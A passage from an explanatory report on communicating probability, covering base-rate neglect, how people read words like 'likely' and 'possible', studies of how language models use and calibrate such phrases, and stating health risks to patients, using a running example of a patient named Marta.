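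### Do language models neglect base rates?

A chatbot that neglects base rates will pass the error on to its users, however well it words the answer. Early results were mixed. *CogBias* (2026), a test of cognitive biases in language models, cites a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. But Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, gave GPT-4 and a Gemini model short medical cases and found several strong biases, though base-rate neglect was not among them. In a case about a positive viral screening test, the models allowed for false positives 94% of the time in one version and 93% in the other.

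Recent language models make almost no errors when the problem supplies all the numbers. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on problems that stated a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test. GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave answers very close to those from Bayes' rule, and so did Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model.

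When Jhang put such numbers into stories, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's answers were off by an average of 30 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 11. A prompt that focused GPT-4o mini on the updated probability reduced its error to about 6 points. Asking it for five weighted guesses instead of one increased the error to 19. Each average comes from only four problems, and both models are weak by current standards, so the figures are better evidence of the format's effect than of how a leading chatbot would perform.

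Training can also make a model give base rates too much weight. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six small open models whether German texts were by a human or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. Going from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of the answer "AI" by 16. Before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the models multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 4. After it, five of the six multiplied them by at least 39, and one by more than 50,000, partly because the trained models gave more extreme answers in general. The size of the effect also depended on whether the prompt named the share of AI texts or the share of human texts first.

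Correct arithmetic does not guarantee a useful answer. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) gave models a starting probability and a hesitant report from another person. In nine of the ten set-ups, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. But sometimes they answered exactly 50%, which the study counts as declining to judge. A user could not tell this from a real estimate of 50%.

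The inputs to Bayes' rule can also be wrong. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a scenario in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and one of them recently performed surgery. Both models' estimates of who was the doctor came close to Bayes' rule. But in at least 99% of trials, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the surgeon certain to be the doctor. Claude put the probability that the surgeon was the doctor at 100% in all 210 sessions when it estimated that share first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated the share last. Both models also condemned a person who reasoned as they had, an example of the moral objection to judging individuals by group statistics.

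People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot rarely mention a base rate, so the model has to supply one. It may rely on how often its training texts mention a disease, which can differ greatly from how often people have it. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* illustrates this error with the case of a young woman with a movable breast lump. A model that suggests cancer is giving the more memorable diagnosis, but a harmless growth is far more common at her age. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* warns that the probability a model assigns to its next word is not the probability of disease before a test.

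*MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model acting alone as a doctor with a system that leaves the probability calculations to a separate program. Across 49 diseases, the model alone did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones, while the combined system did about equally well on all of them. *MoBayes* attributes this gap to how often diseases appear in the training text. That is plausible, but a doctor who uses base rates correctly will also miss rare diseases more often than common ones, because she needs stronger evidence before she diagnoses them. Lower accuracy on rare diseases is therefore weak evidence that the model's base rates are wrong. A better test would compare the base rates a model assumes with real disease statistics.

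### Starting rate, evidence, result

A speaker can make base-rate neglect less likely by giving the starting rate first, then the evidence, then the result. The order alone will not prevent the error, since it made no difference in the taxicab problem. But people there had to work out the result themselves, and here the speaker provides it. The starting rate should describe people who are recognizably like the listener, because people tend to ignore a base rate that seems unrelated to the case. The speaker should also include the false alarms in the evidence and avoid the word "accurate".

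For Marta, the answer could be: "Of 1,000 women in their forties with your symptoms, about 120 have this disease. The blood test is positive for about 108 of them, and also for about 79 of the 880 who don't have it. So of the 187 women who test positive, 108 have the disease, or about 58%."

An answer in this form also lets other people check the starting rate, which they could not do with "you probably have it". If Marta's doctor knows that only 60 in 1,000 of his own patients with these symptoms have the disease, he can replace the 120 with 60 and find that her chance is about 39%.

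## What do people hear in "likely", "possible" and "unlikely"?

The chatbot first told Marta that she "probably" had the disease. She has to judge how likely that makes it, and the chatbot gets no information about her judgment. Psychologists call words like this verbal probability phrases. American intelligence analysts relied on them heavily, and in 1951 one analyst discovered that they can fail badly.

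### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to approve the text, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that he then asked the rest of the board, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

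Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, decided to fix the meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and looked for a number to match each, but this drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. So they started from the numbers instead and settled on five levels:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
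| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They deliberately left out "possible". Kent wanted analysts to use it only for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and to stop writing "serious possibility" or "just possible".

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that his definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued, and he admitted, that many readers are poets too and will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. The CIA later republished Kent's essay with a note that his efforts "did not prevail".

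Many organizations now have scales like Kent's, but the scales differ. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American intelligence standard, in which "likely" means 55% to 80%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) lists three others, in which it means 60% to 90% (NATO), 66% to 90% (the European Food Safety Authority) and 66% to 100% (the UN's climate panel). Marta's 58% chance of disease would therefore be "likely" on the American scale, an "even chance" on NATO's and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's. Forensic scientists have their own scales.

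Teigen points out that organizations rarely check whether readers understand the words as intended. He also notes that the scales assume only two possible outcomes. In a raffle where everyone holds one ticket, for example, all the players have an "even chance" of winning, but that chance is far below 50%.

### How much readings vary

Some of these words have a fairly stable meaning when averaged over many people. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled earlier studies in 1990 and, like later reviewers, put "likely" at roughly 70% and "unlikely" at roughly 20%. "Possible" was an exception, because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

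Kent had already described the two meanings of "possible". Some people use it for anything between impossible and certain. Others use it as the last step in the series "certain, probable, possible", for a chance below 40%, 30% or even 20%. Answers then cluster in two places, and the average can be a number nobody had in mind. If half of a group takes "possible" to mean 50% and the other half 10%, the average is 30%. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey from Kent's time, Wark found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about most other expressions.

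The largest collection of evidence on laypeople comes from medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies, 24 of which asked people to put numbers on words like "likely".

| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study average | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
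| Unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | not reported |
| Common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 10% to 100% |
| Probable | 70% | 66% to 74% | 20% to 100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66% to 94% | not reported |
| Very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |

The last column exaggerates the problem, because one careless answer can widen a range. The study averages are better evidence because each covers a whole group of people. Those averages differed by 37 points for "common", and adding "very" raised the pooled average by only about one point. The averages for "probable" varied much less. Even so, a typical listener would take "probably" to mean about 70%, which is 12 points too high for Marta.

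### "Common" side effects

Defining a word does little good if readers never see the definition. In 1998 the European Commission recommended that drug leaflets use "common" for side effects that occur in 1% to 10% of patients and "rare" for those that occur in 0.01% to 0.1%. On average, laypeople take "common" to mean 59% and "rare" to mean 10%.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomized trials that measured the effect of these words. Everyone read a short leaflet about a drug. Some leaflets gave the frequency of a side effect in the Commission's words and others gave it in numbers. People who read words made higher estimates:

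| Word on the leaflet | Average increase over numbers |
|---|---|
| Very common | 32 points |
| Common | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 11 points |
| Rare | 10 points |

They were also less satisfied with the leaflet and less willing to take the drug. For "very common" side effects, their willingness was 1.45 points lower on a six-point scale.

People also made mistakes when they were given numbers. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of people who had just read a number gave the correct figure when asked for their estimate, and many guessed too high. Büchter and colleagues suggest that some of them may have thought their own risk was above average.

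These trials don't show that people always overestimate a probability when it is described in words. All of them used the Commission's definitions, and "common" is a poor name for something that happens to one patient in twenty. The same readers' estimates would have been roughly right if the leaflets had used "common" for side effects that half of all patients get. Most participants were also imagining an illness they did not have.

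### Phrases that point up or down

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead people to opposite decisions. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people read about Marianne, a migraine patient who was considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" it would help said she should try it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30% to 35%. In a third group, which was given the probability as a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

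Teigen calls this property directionality. "Possible", "likely" and "a chance" direct attention to the event happening, while "uncertain", "doubtful" and "unlikely" direct it to the event not happening. One way to find a phrase's direction is to ask people to complete a sentence containing it. They explain why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning by mentioning her strengths, and why her winning is "uncertain" by mentioning her opponent's strengths.

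People who hear that it is "possible" a colleague lied tend to think of reasons why he might have, while those who hear that it is "doubtful" tend to think of reasons why he might not have. The speaker may not have intended either effect. People also choose a phrase partly based on what they previously expected. They tend to call a 60% chance "probable" if it has risen from 30% and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90%.

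Numbers also draw attention to one outcome, though less strongly than words do. When people completed sentences about a team with a 30% chance of success, they gave reasons for success about half the time, although failure was more than twice as likely. When the outcome was bad, most of the reasons given were for it happening, even at lower percentages. So hearing that there is a 30% chance the colleague lied may still make people think of reasons to suspect him. Teigen suggests that speakers may need to alternate between the two outcomes, which here would mean adding that there is a 70% chance he told the truth.

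Direction also affects how people combine opinions. Teigen cites a study in which two financial analysts each tell people that a stock is "rather likely" to rise, and people conclude that a rise is "quite likely". When both analysts instead say that a rise is "not completely certain", people think it less likely than either analyst suggested. If Marta's chatbot and her sister both say she probably has the disease, she may become more confident, even if her sister is only repeating what the chatbot said.

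### When the news is bad for the listener

Several studies have found that people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is more serious. In 1990, Elke Weber and Denis Hilton suggested that severe events draw attention to higher probabilities, which they called a "worry effect". In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert propose a social explanation. People often use "possibly" to soften bad news they are sure of, so a listener who suspects tact will assume the bad outcome is more likely than the speaker says.

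Researchers asked people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" go deaf. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so base rates could not explain any difference in the answers. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether he had used the word because he was unsure or to be tactful. The analysis covered the 810 people who thought deafness was the worse news.

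| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best-matching probability, everyone | 59% | 67% |
| Among those who thought he was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Among those who thought he was being tactful | 71% | 74% |

Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, the effect of severity disappeared (57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness). This fits the tact explanation well but doesn't prove it, because the question about tact came after the ratings. Some people may have settled on a high probability first and attributed it to tact afterwards.

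The effect of severity is also less general than these results suggest. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people on average took "common" to mean a 43% chance for severe side effects and a 50% chance for mild ones. This may be because people expect severe side effects to be rarer. Bonnefon and Villejoubert removed that difference by choosing two equally common conditions. People are also less likely to read tact into a leaflet than into a doctor's words, since a leaflet does not address one particular patient.

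Tact matters most when the claim is about the listener, as in medical news or criticism. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) argue in *Communicating likelihood and managing face* that speakers use phrases such as "probable" to soften criticism of the listener. People read "possibly" and "probably" as higher probabilities in such remarks than in neutral ones. If a chatbot tells a man that he was "possibly" unfair to his brother, he may take it to mean that he was unfair.

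Listeners who suspect that a speaker is being tactful are often right. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to choose one of seven phrases to tell a friend about a 50% chance that his newly bought car would break down or, in another story, that his shares would lose value. When the participants explained their choices afterwards, they said in about 42% of cases that they had wanted to be tactful or to protect themselves in case they were wrong. In the car story, 51% of the tactful speakers chose a phrase that meant less than 50%, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to inform.

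A listener can't tell from the word alone which kind of speaker she is hearing. Using numbers instead may not solve this, since Sirota and Juanchich cite earlier experiments in which people who thought a speaker was being polite also adjusted his numbers upwards. All of these experiments involved human speakers, and people may think a chatbot is being polite more or less often than they think a doctor is.

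### Words, numbers or both

The obvious remedy is to tell readers what the words mean. Wintle and colleagues compared ways of doing this in a study of 924 people. Participants read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer had in mind. The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official range for the phrase. If the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they span together, an overlap of 53%.

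| How readers could learn the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking on a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By holding the mouse over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it, and those who did looked at the table for about two of the eight sentences. The range in brackets worked far better, but the test was easy because the answer was in the sentence and readers only had to repeat it. "Unlikely" caused more disagreement than "likely", perhaps because it draws attention to the event not happening.

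In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested with 1,202 people whether the word is still needed when a numerical range is given. Participants first saw NATO's scale, then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as a range ("60% - 90%" or "10% - 40%") or as both.

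When people saw only words, 40% of their best estimates fell inside NATO's range, compared with 69% when they saw only numbers or both. Adding the word to the number therefore made no difference. The median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%. In the words-only group, 37% of people answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 9% of those who saw both and 6% of those who saw only numbers. About one in nine people in the words-only group gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin think these people may be unable to translate the words into numbers.

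That result probably overstates the problem. Participants read that it was likely or unlikely that *half* of the civilians would survive (or die). In the version without numbers, "half" was the only proportion they saw, so some may have repeated it. Wintle's participants, who read ordinary sentences, put "likely" at 73% and "unlikely" at 29% on average. But the advantage of numbers over words alone appeared in both experiments, and it remained when Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50%.

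Adding a word to a number may even make people's estimates worse. Mandel and Irwin cite a trial by Peter Knapp and colleagues in which patients overestimated the risk of a side effect far more when a leaflet said "common" as well as "up to 1 in 10" than when it gave only the number. Again, readers take the word to mean a much higher probability than the number given, and a better-chosen word might have misled patients less.

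A range in brackets can mislead in another way. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines "likely" and would be the same for every patient, but Marta might reasonably think it describes the uncertainty in the estimate for her. The chatbot can avoid this by giving the 58% it calculated.

### The case for words

Most patients want numbers. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues found, a majority preferred numbers, alone or with words. Speakers tend to prefer words, partly because words are easier to produce, but also for better reasons.

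A number can look more exact than the evidence behind it. A doctor who has examined a feverish patient for five minutes can honestly say that the patient likely has the flu, but "70%" would suggest a calculation she never made. David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed the congruence principle, which holds that an estimate should be as precise as the evidence allows. Kent used "possible" in a similar way, to tell readers that something was important enough to plan for even though nobody could give its odds.

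Words can also show where the uncertainty comes from. Teigen describes research in which people mostly used "likely" and "chance" for uncertainty in the world, and "sure" and "confident" for the limits of what they knew. This is close to the difference between event probability and answer confidence. An AI system could tell Marta, "There is a 58% chance that you have the disease, but I am not very sure of that figure." This gives the event probability as a number and the answer confidence in words, so she is less likely to confuse them than if she read two percentages.

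The objection about false precision applies to single figures more than to numbers in general. A speaker can say "about 60%" or "between 40% and 70%", and a wide range shows that the evidence is weak while still telling the listener roughly where the probability lies. However, people often think that every value inside a range is equally likely. Resistance to numbers can fade with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that began adding figures to its forecasts in 2004, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts objected at first that this looked too scientific, but they grew used to it and became more attentive to their own judgments.

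Suppose the chatbot had no records for people with Marta's test result and could say only that her chance was between 35% and 60%. "Possibly" would fairly describe that evidence, but she might take it to mean 20%, or think the chatbot was being kind and assume 75%. Saying "Somewhere between 35% and 60%, and I can't narrow it down further" would be just as cautious and would rule out both numbers.

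## Do language models use these words as people do?

On average, people take "probably" to mean about 70%. If Marta does too, she will misunderstand the chatbot when it uses the word for 50% or 90%. Researchers have tested how models use such words by asking them what number a word stands for, and by giving them a number and asking for a word. They have also checked whether a model hedges more when it is less sure of its answer.

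### From words to numbers

Mayank Kejriwal and two colleagues at the University of Southern California had several models put numbers on 17 phrases, such as "probable" and "we doubt", in dozens of scenarios. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the university's Information Sciences Institute, reports that the models' answers differed significantly from people's for 13 of the phrases. The models agreed closely with people on "almost certain" and "almost no chance", and the gaps were largest in the middle of the scale. GPT-4 often put "likely" near 80%, while people put it at about two thirds. The models also gave "likely", "very likely" and "probably" overlapping ranges, although people often hear a difference.

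The size of the gap depends on the people surveyed. In the medical studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, participants put "likely" at 72%, which would leave a gap of only about 8 points. The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and ERNIE-4.0) are also several generations old. GPT-3.5 sometimes matched people better than GPT-4 did, so we can't assume that stronger models come closer to human usage.

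The models' estimates also depended on the wording around the phrase. Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, writes that the estimates often shifted when a prompt changed from English to Chinese, and often became more rigid when it changed from "he" to "she". Ballon instead reports that the answers varied less across scenarios when either "he" or "she" replaced "they", and that it made no difference which. Claims about one person usually contain "he" or "she", so if Ballon's account is right, the effect would appear in most of the sentences this report covers. Lower variation isn't obviously a fault, though, since a word that stands for the same number in every scenario is easier to interpret.

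Newer models use these words more like people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 phrases stands for. They asked about each phrase ten times and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people, and nearly all of them put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" at about 0%, 50% and 100%. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also disagreed with each other most about this word. People disagree about it too, and their average in the pooled medical studies is 43%.

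The models gave most of the other phrases slightly higher numbers than people did. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and the models' add up to about 96%, so the models' numbers are about 5 points higher per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference is only about 1 point per phrase. Two people chosen at random can easily differ by more than that.

Petridis and colleagues also measured a larger upward shift for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable", by 2.1 points on average. This difference was of borderline statistical significance, and it was no longer significant when the models had to explain their answers. The researchers call the result suggestive. If it is real, a patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" may imagine a lower risk than the model associates with the word.

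Some models use these words inconsistently. In a second test, the researchers gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word, then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's second number was off by 4.5 points on average and GPT-5's by 4.6. A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would be off by 25 on average. Four small models did worse: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen 14B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. When Petridis and colleagues repeated the same number five times, GPT-5.4 chose the same word nearly every time, while Gemma 4 8B used about three different words.

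Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it occasionally led a small model to a badly wrong answer. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, put "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

Probability words are harder to interpret in a real message than in isolation, because they are attached to a claim that the model may have grounds to accept or reject. Petridis and colleagues cite *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, in which Belém, Kelly and colleagues asked models to estimate how sure a speaker was of a statement. The models gave the same phrase a higher number when they themselves judged the statement true. People do this too, but much less. Suppose Marta's doctor writes that a lump is "possibly" cancer, and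 she pastes the letter into a chatbot that would have suggested cancer anyway. The chatbot may tell her that the doctor is more worried than he is.

### Do a model's hedges track its own confidence?

A model can correctly define "probably" as about 70% and still use it for answers that are right 95% of the time, or 40%. The models did worse at matching such words to the accuracy of their answers than at defining them.

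Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, gave models factual questions and scored how confident each answer sounded, using a small program trained on people's ratings of such sentences. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would sound more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model whose hedges were unrelated to whether its answers were correct would score 50%. On hard factual questions, GPT-5 scored 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62%. When the prompt told the models to hedge if they were unsure, Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 82%, but GPT-5 reached only 53%.

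Stating confidence as a number instead of in words did not reliably improve scores. GPT-5 did much better with numbers, scoring 72%, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped to 49%.

Tao and colleagues judged the hedges by how they sound to people. But a model that used "perhaps" in an unusual way could still be useful if it did so consistently, because listeners could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

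They first needed a measure of confidence that did not depend on the model's wording. After a model had answered a question, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original. If the model wrote "I think the bridge opened in 1932" and one of ten new answers gave another year, its confidence in that sentence was 90%. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in a task that contained the same hedge, and called the result the hedge's marker internal confidence:

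MIC("I think") = (1/S) × the sum of the model's confidence in each of the S sentences containing "I think"

If a model uses "I think" consistently, its average confidence when using the phrase in one batch of questions should predict its confidence the next time it uses the phrase. The table shows how far off these predictions were for four of the models.

| Model | New questions from the same task | Questions from a different task |
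|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 points | 13 points |
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points |

The predictions worked fairly well within a task and worse across tasks. If someone learned how sure GPT-5 is when it hedges on one kind of question, they would misjudge its confidence on another kind by an average of 26 points. So if Marta has used a chatbot for months for help with her tax return, she can't rely on that experience to interpret "probably" when she asks about her thyroid.

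Gemini 3.1 Pro's small errors are less impressive because its hedges all went with nearly the same level of confidence. Within a task, the averages for its different hedges varied by only about 8% of their mean. Such small differences make the confidence behind each hedge easy to predict, but they also mean the hedges are not very informative. The other models' hedges were also bunched together, though usually less tightly.

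Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A listener can learn something from whether such models hedge, but much less from whether they say "probably" or "possibly".

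Liu and Cohan's measure has a weakness, which is that a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as confident. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used correct answers instead. They had models answer questions with hedges, and then searched for the set of numbers, one per phrase, that best predicted which answers were right. These are some of the results for GPT-4o on science questions:

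| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Fitted value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

The value in the last row more plausibly results from too little data than from GPT-4o being wrong every time it called an answer "likely". The fit used 300 questions from each dataset, so the rarer phrases probably appeared in only a handful of answers. Seven other phrases in the full table have exactly the same value as "very likely", including "because" and "can", which are hardly hedges.

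The tables for GPT-3.5 are even stranger. On medical exam questions, "likely" got a value of 99.7% and "highly likely" got 0.8%. "Not completely confident" got 0.3% on the medical questions and 76% on the science questions. Duan and colleagues conclude that we can't directly apply tables of what people mean by these phrases to models. They may well be right, but the individual values are too unstable to show what each phrase means, and both models are old.

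### Explaining another system's score

A hospital might calculate Marta's risk with a statistical model and use a chatbot only to explain the result. The chatbot would then have to choose suitable words for a known probability, but it would not have to estimate that probability or its own confidence.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this task. They simulated the output of a risk model as a list of 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. The estimates in a list clustered around one value, the likelihood, which ranged from 5% to 95% in ten steps. How tightly they clustered represented the uncertainty. The researchers controlled this with a number k, which works like the size of the sample behind the estimate and ranged from 50 to 950, also in ten steps. (Formally, they drew each list from a Beta distribution with mode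 m and parameters α = m(k − 2) + 1 and β = (1 − m)(k − 2) + 1.)

Each of the 100 combinations appeared in six stories. In one, a doctor consults an AI model about a patient's risk of cancer to help decide whether to start chemotherapy. In another, a patient in severe pain may go into anaphylactic shock if given a drug. The others concerned floods, a bet, restaurants and the northern lights. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated every prompt ten times at each of ten settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

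Each model's score measures how consistently the model used stronger words for higher values. The score compares pairs of answers that used different words and finds the share in which the stronger word went with the higher value, counting ties as half. It then multiplies that share by log(number of words used) ÷ log(7), which penalizes models that use only a few of the seven words. A perfect score is 1.

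| Model | Likelihood score | Uncertainty score | Consistency of likelihood words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.96 |

The last column shows how often a model chose the same word when given the same prompt again. DeepSeek-R1 7B was very consistent but had the worst likelihood score, so a hospital that tested its chatbot only for consistency could miss a serious fault.

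To express likelihood, GPT-5.4 used one word for each probability, and the story made almost no difference to its choice. Its words were also close to published scales, including the UN climate panel's. They were off by 8 points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models.

No model described uncertainty well. Most chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" however widely the estimates were spread. The researchers suspected that the models had trouble summarizing 100 raw numbers, so they reran the experiment with the likelihood and k stated in the prompt. No model improved, and several of the smaller ones got slightly worse. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty turning a known quantity into words.

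GPT-5.4 may distinguish degrees of uncertainty better than its score of 0.37 suggests, but using only a few of the seven words. The uncertainty test was harder to pass than it appears, because a model that used only two of the words, in perfect order, would score 0.36. When the researchers scored the answers against the actual spread of the estimates instead of k, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, about what a model would get for using three words in perfect order.

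It also had little reason to use the extreme words. Even the most uncertain lists had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which is too small to call "completely uncertain". The models also saw one list at a time, with nothing to show what counted as a wide spread. People roughly agree on what "likely" means, but there is no convention for whether a sample of 350 makes an estimate "somewhat" or "highly" certain. The lack of a convention could explain why stating k didn't help. People might have done no better, but the researchers did not test any.

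The stakes had no consistent effect on the scores. The smaller models' scores varied by story but were not systematically better or worse in the medical ones. Real patients may affect a chatbot in other ways. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, studied how commercial chatbots interpret words such as "rare" and "common". According to Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, the study found that chatbots were less likely to explain a probability when the condition was severe or the user sounded anxious.

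### Would Marta hear too much or too little?

The studies found errors in opposite directions. When models assigned numbers to probability words, the numbers were too high. Kejriwal and Petridis and colleagues infer that listeners will underestimate the model's probabilities, so Marta would take a word to mean 70% when the chatbot uses it for 80%. But when the nine models Cerda-Mardini tested chose words for given probabilities, all tended to choose words that were too strong, which would make Marta overestimate her risk.

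We can infer how a model chooses words from the first kind of test only if it chooses them by the same rule it uses to interpret them. The small models that failed Petridis's test of going from number to word and back clearly don't. A chatbot that talks to a patient has to choose words, so the second kind of test is closer to Marta's situation. Its results are also more reassuring for large models, since GPT-5.4's words were too strong by only about 1 point on average.

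But GPT-5.4 was the only large, recent model in that experiment. Six of the other eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and are far weaker than the models behind popular chatbots. Their results matter mainly to organizations that run small models on their own computers. No experiment in this section included a model newer than GPT-5.5, and the newest model in the hedging tests was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the newest chatbots may do better.

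Replacing a number with a phrase loses information even when the model chooses the right phrase. On the climate panel's scale, "about as likely as not" covers everything from 33% to 66%, so Marta would get the same phrase for a 58% chance of disease as for a 40% chance. If the hospital's system has already calculated 58%, the chatbot can repeat that number.

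## How should a diagnosis or health risk be stated to the person it concerns?

A patient can misunderstand a correct percentage if she isn't told which group of people and what period of time it covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide to writing materials that help patients choose between treatments, gives the example "Your chance of developing diabetes is 10%." The 10% applies to people with pre-diabetes, whose blood sugar is raised but not yet diabetic, and it covers one year. Someone who hears only the percentage may think it covers her whole life. If 10% of those still without diabetes developed it every year, about 65% of the group would have it after ten years.

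Trevena and colleagues give an example from Gigerenzer. A doctor tells patients that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carries a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem such as impotence. He means that 30% to 50% of patients who take the drug will have such a problem, but some patients may think that something will go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters.

"Every year, 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" prevents both kinds of mistake. The case for naming the period rests more on logic than on experiments, since Trevena and colleagues found no trials that compared ways of presenting a risk over time. A 7% risk of breast cancer is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime, as Waters, Foust and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*. Of the 39 cancer risk websites they examined, 17 gave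 no period.

### Choosing the number

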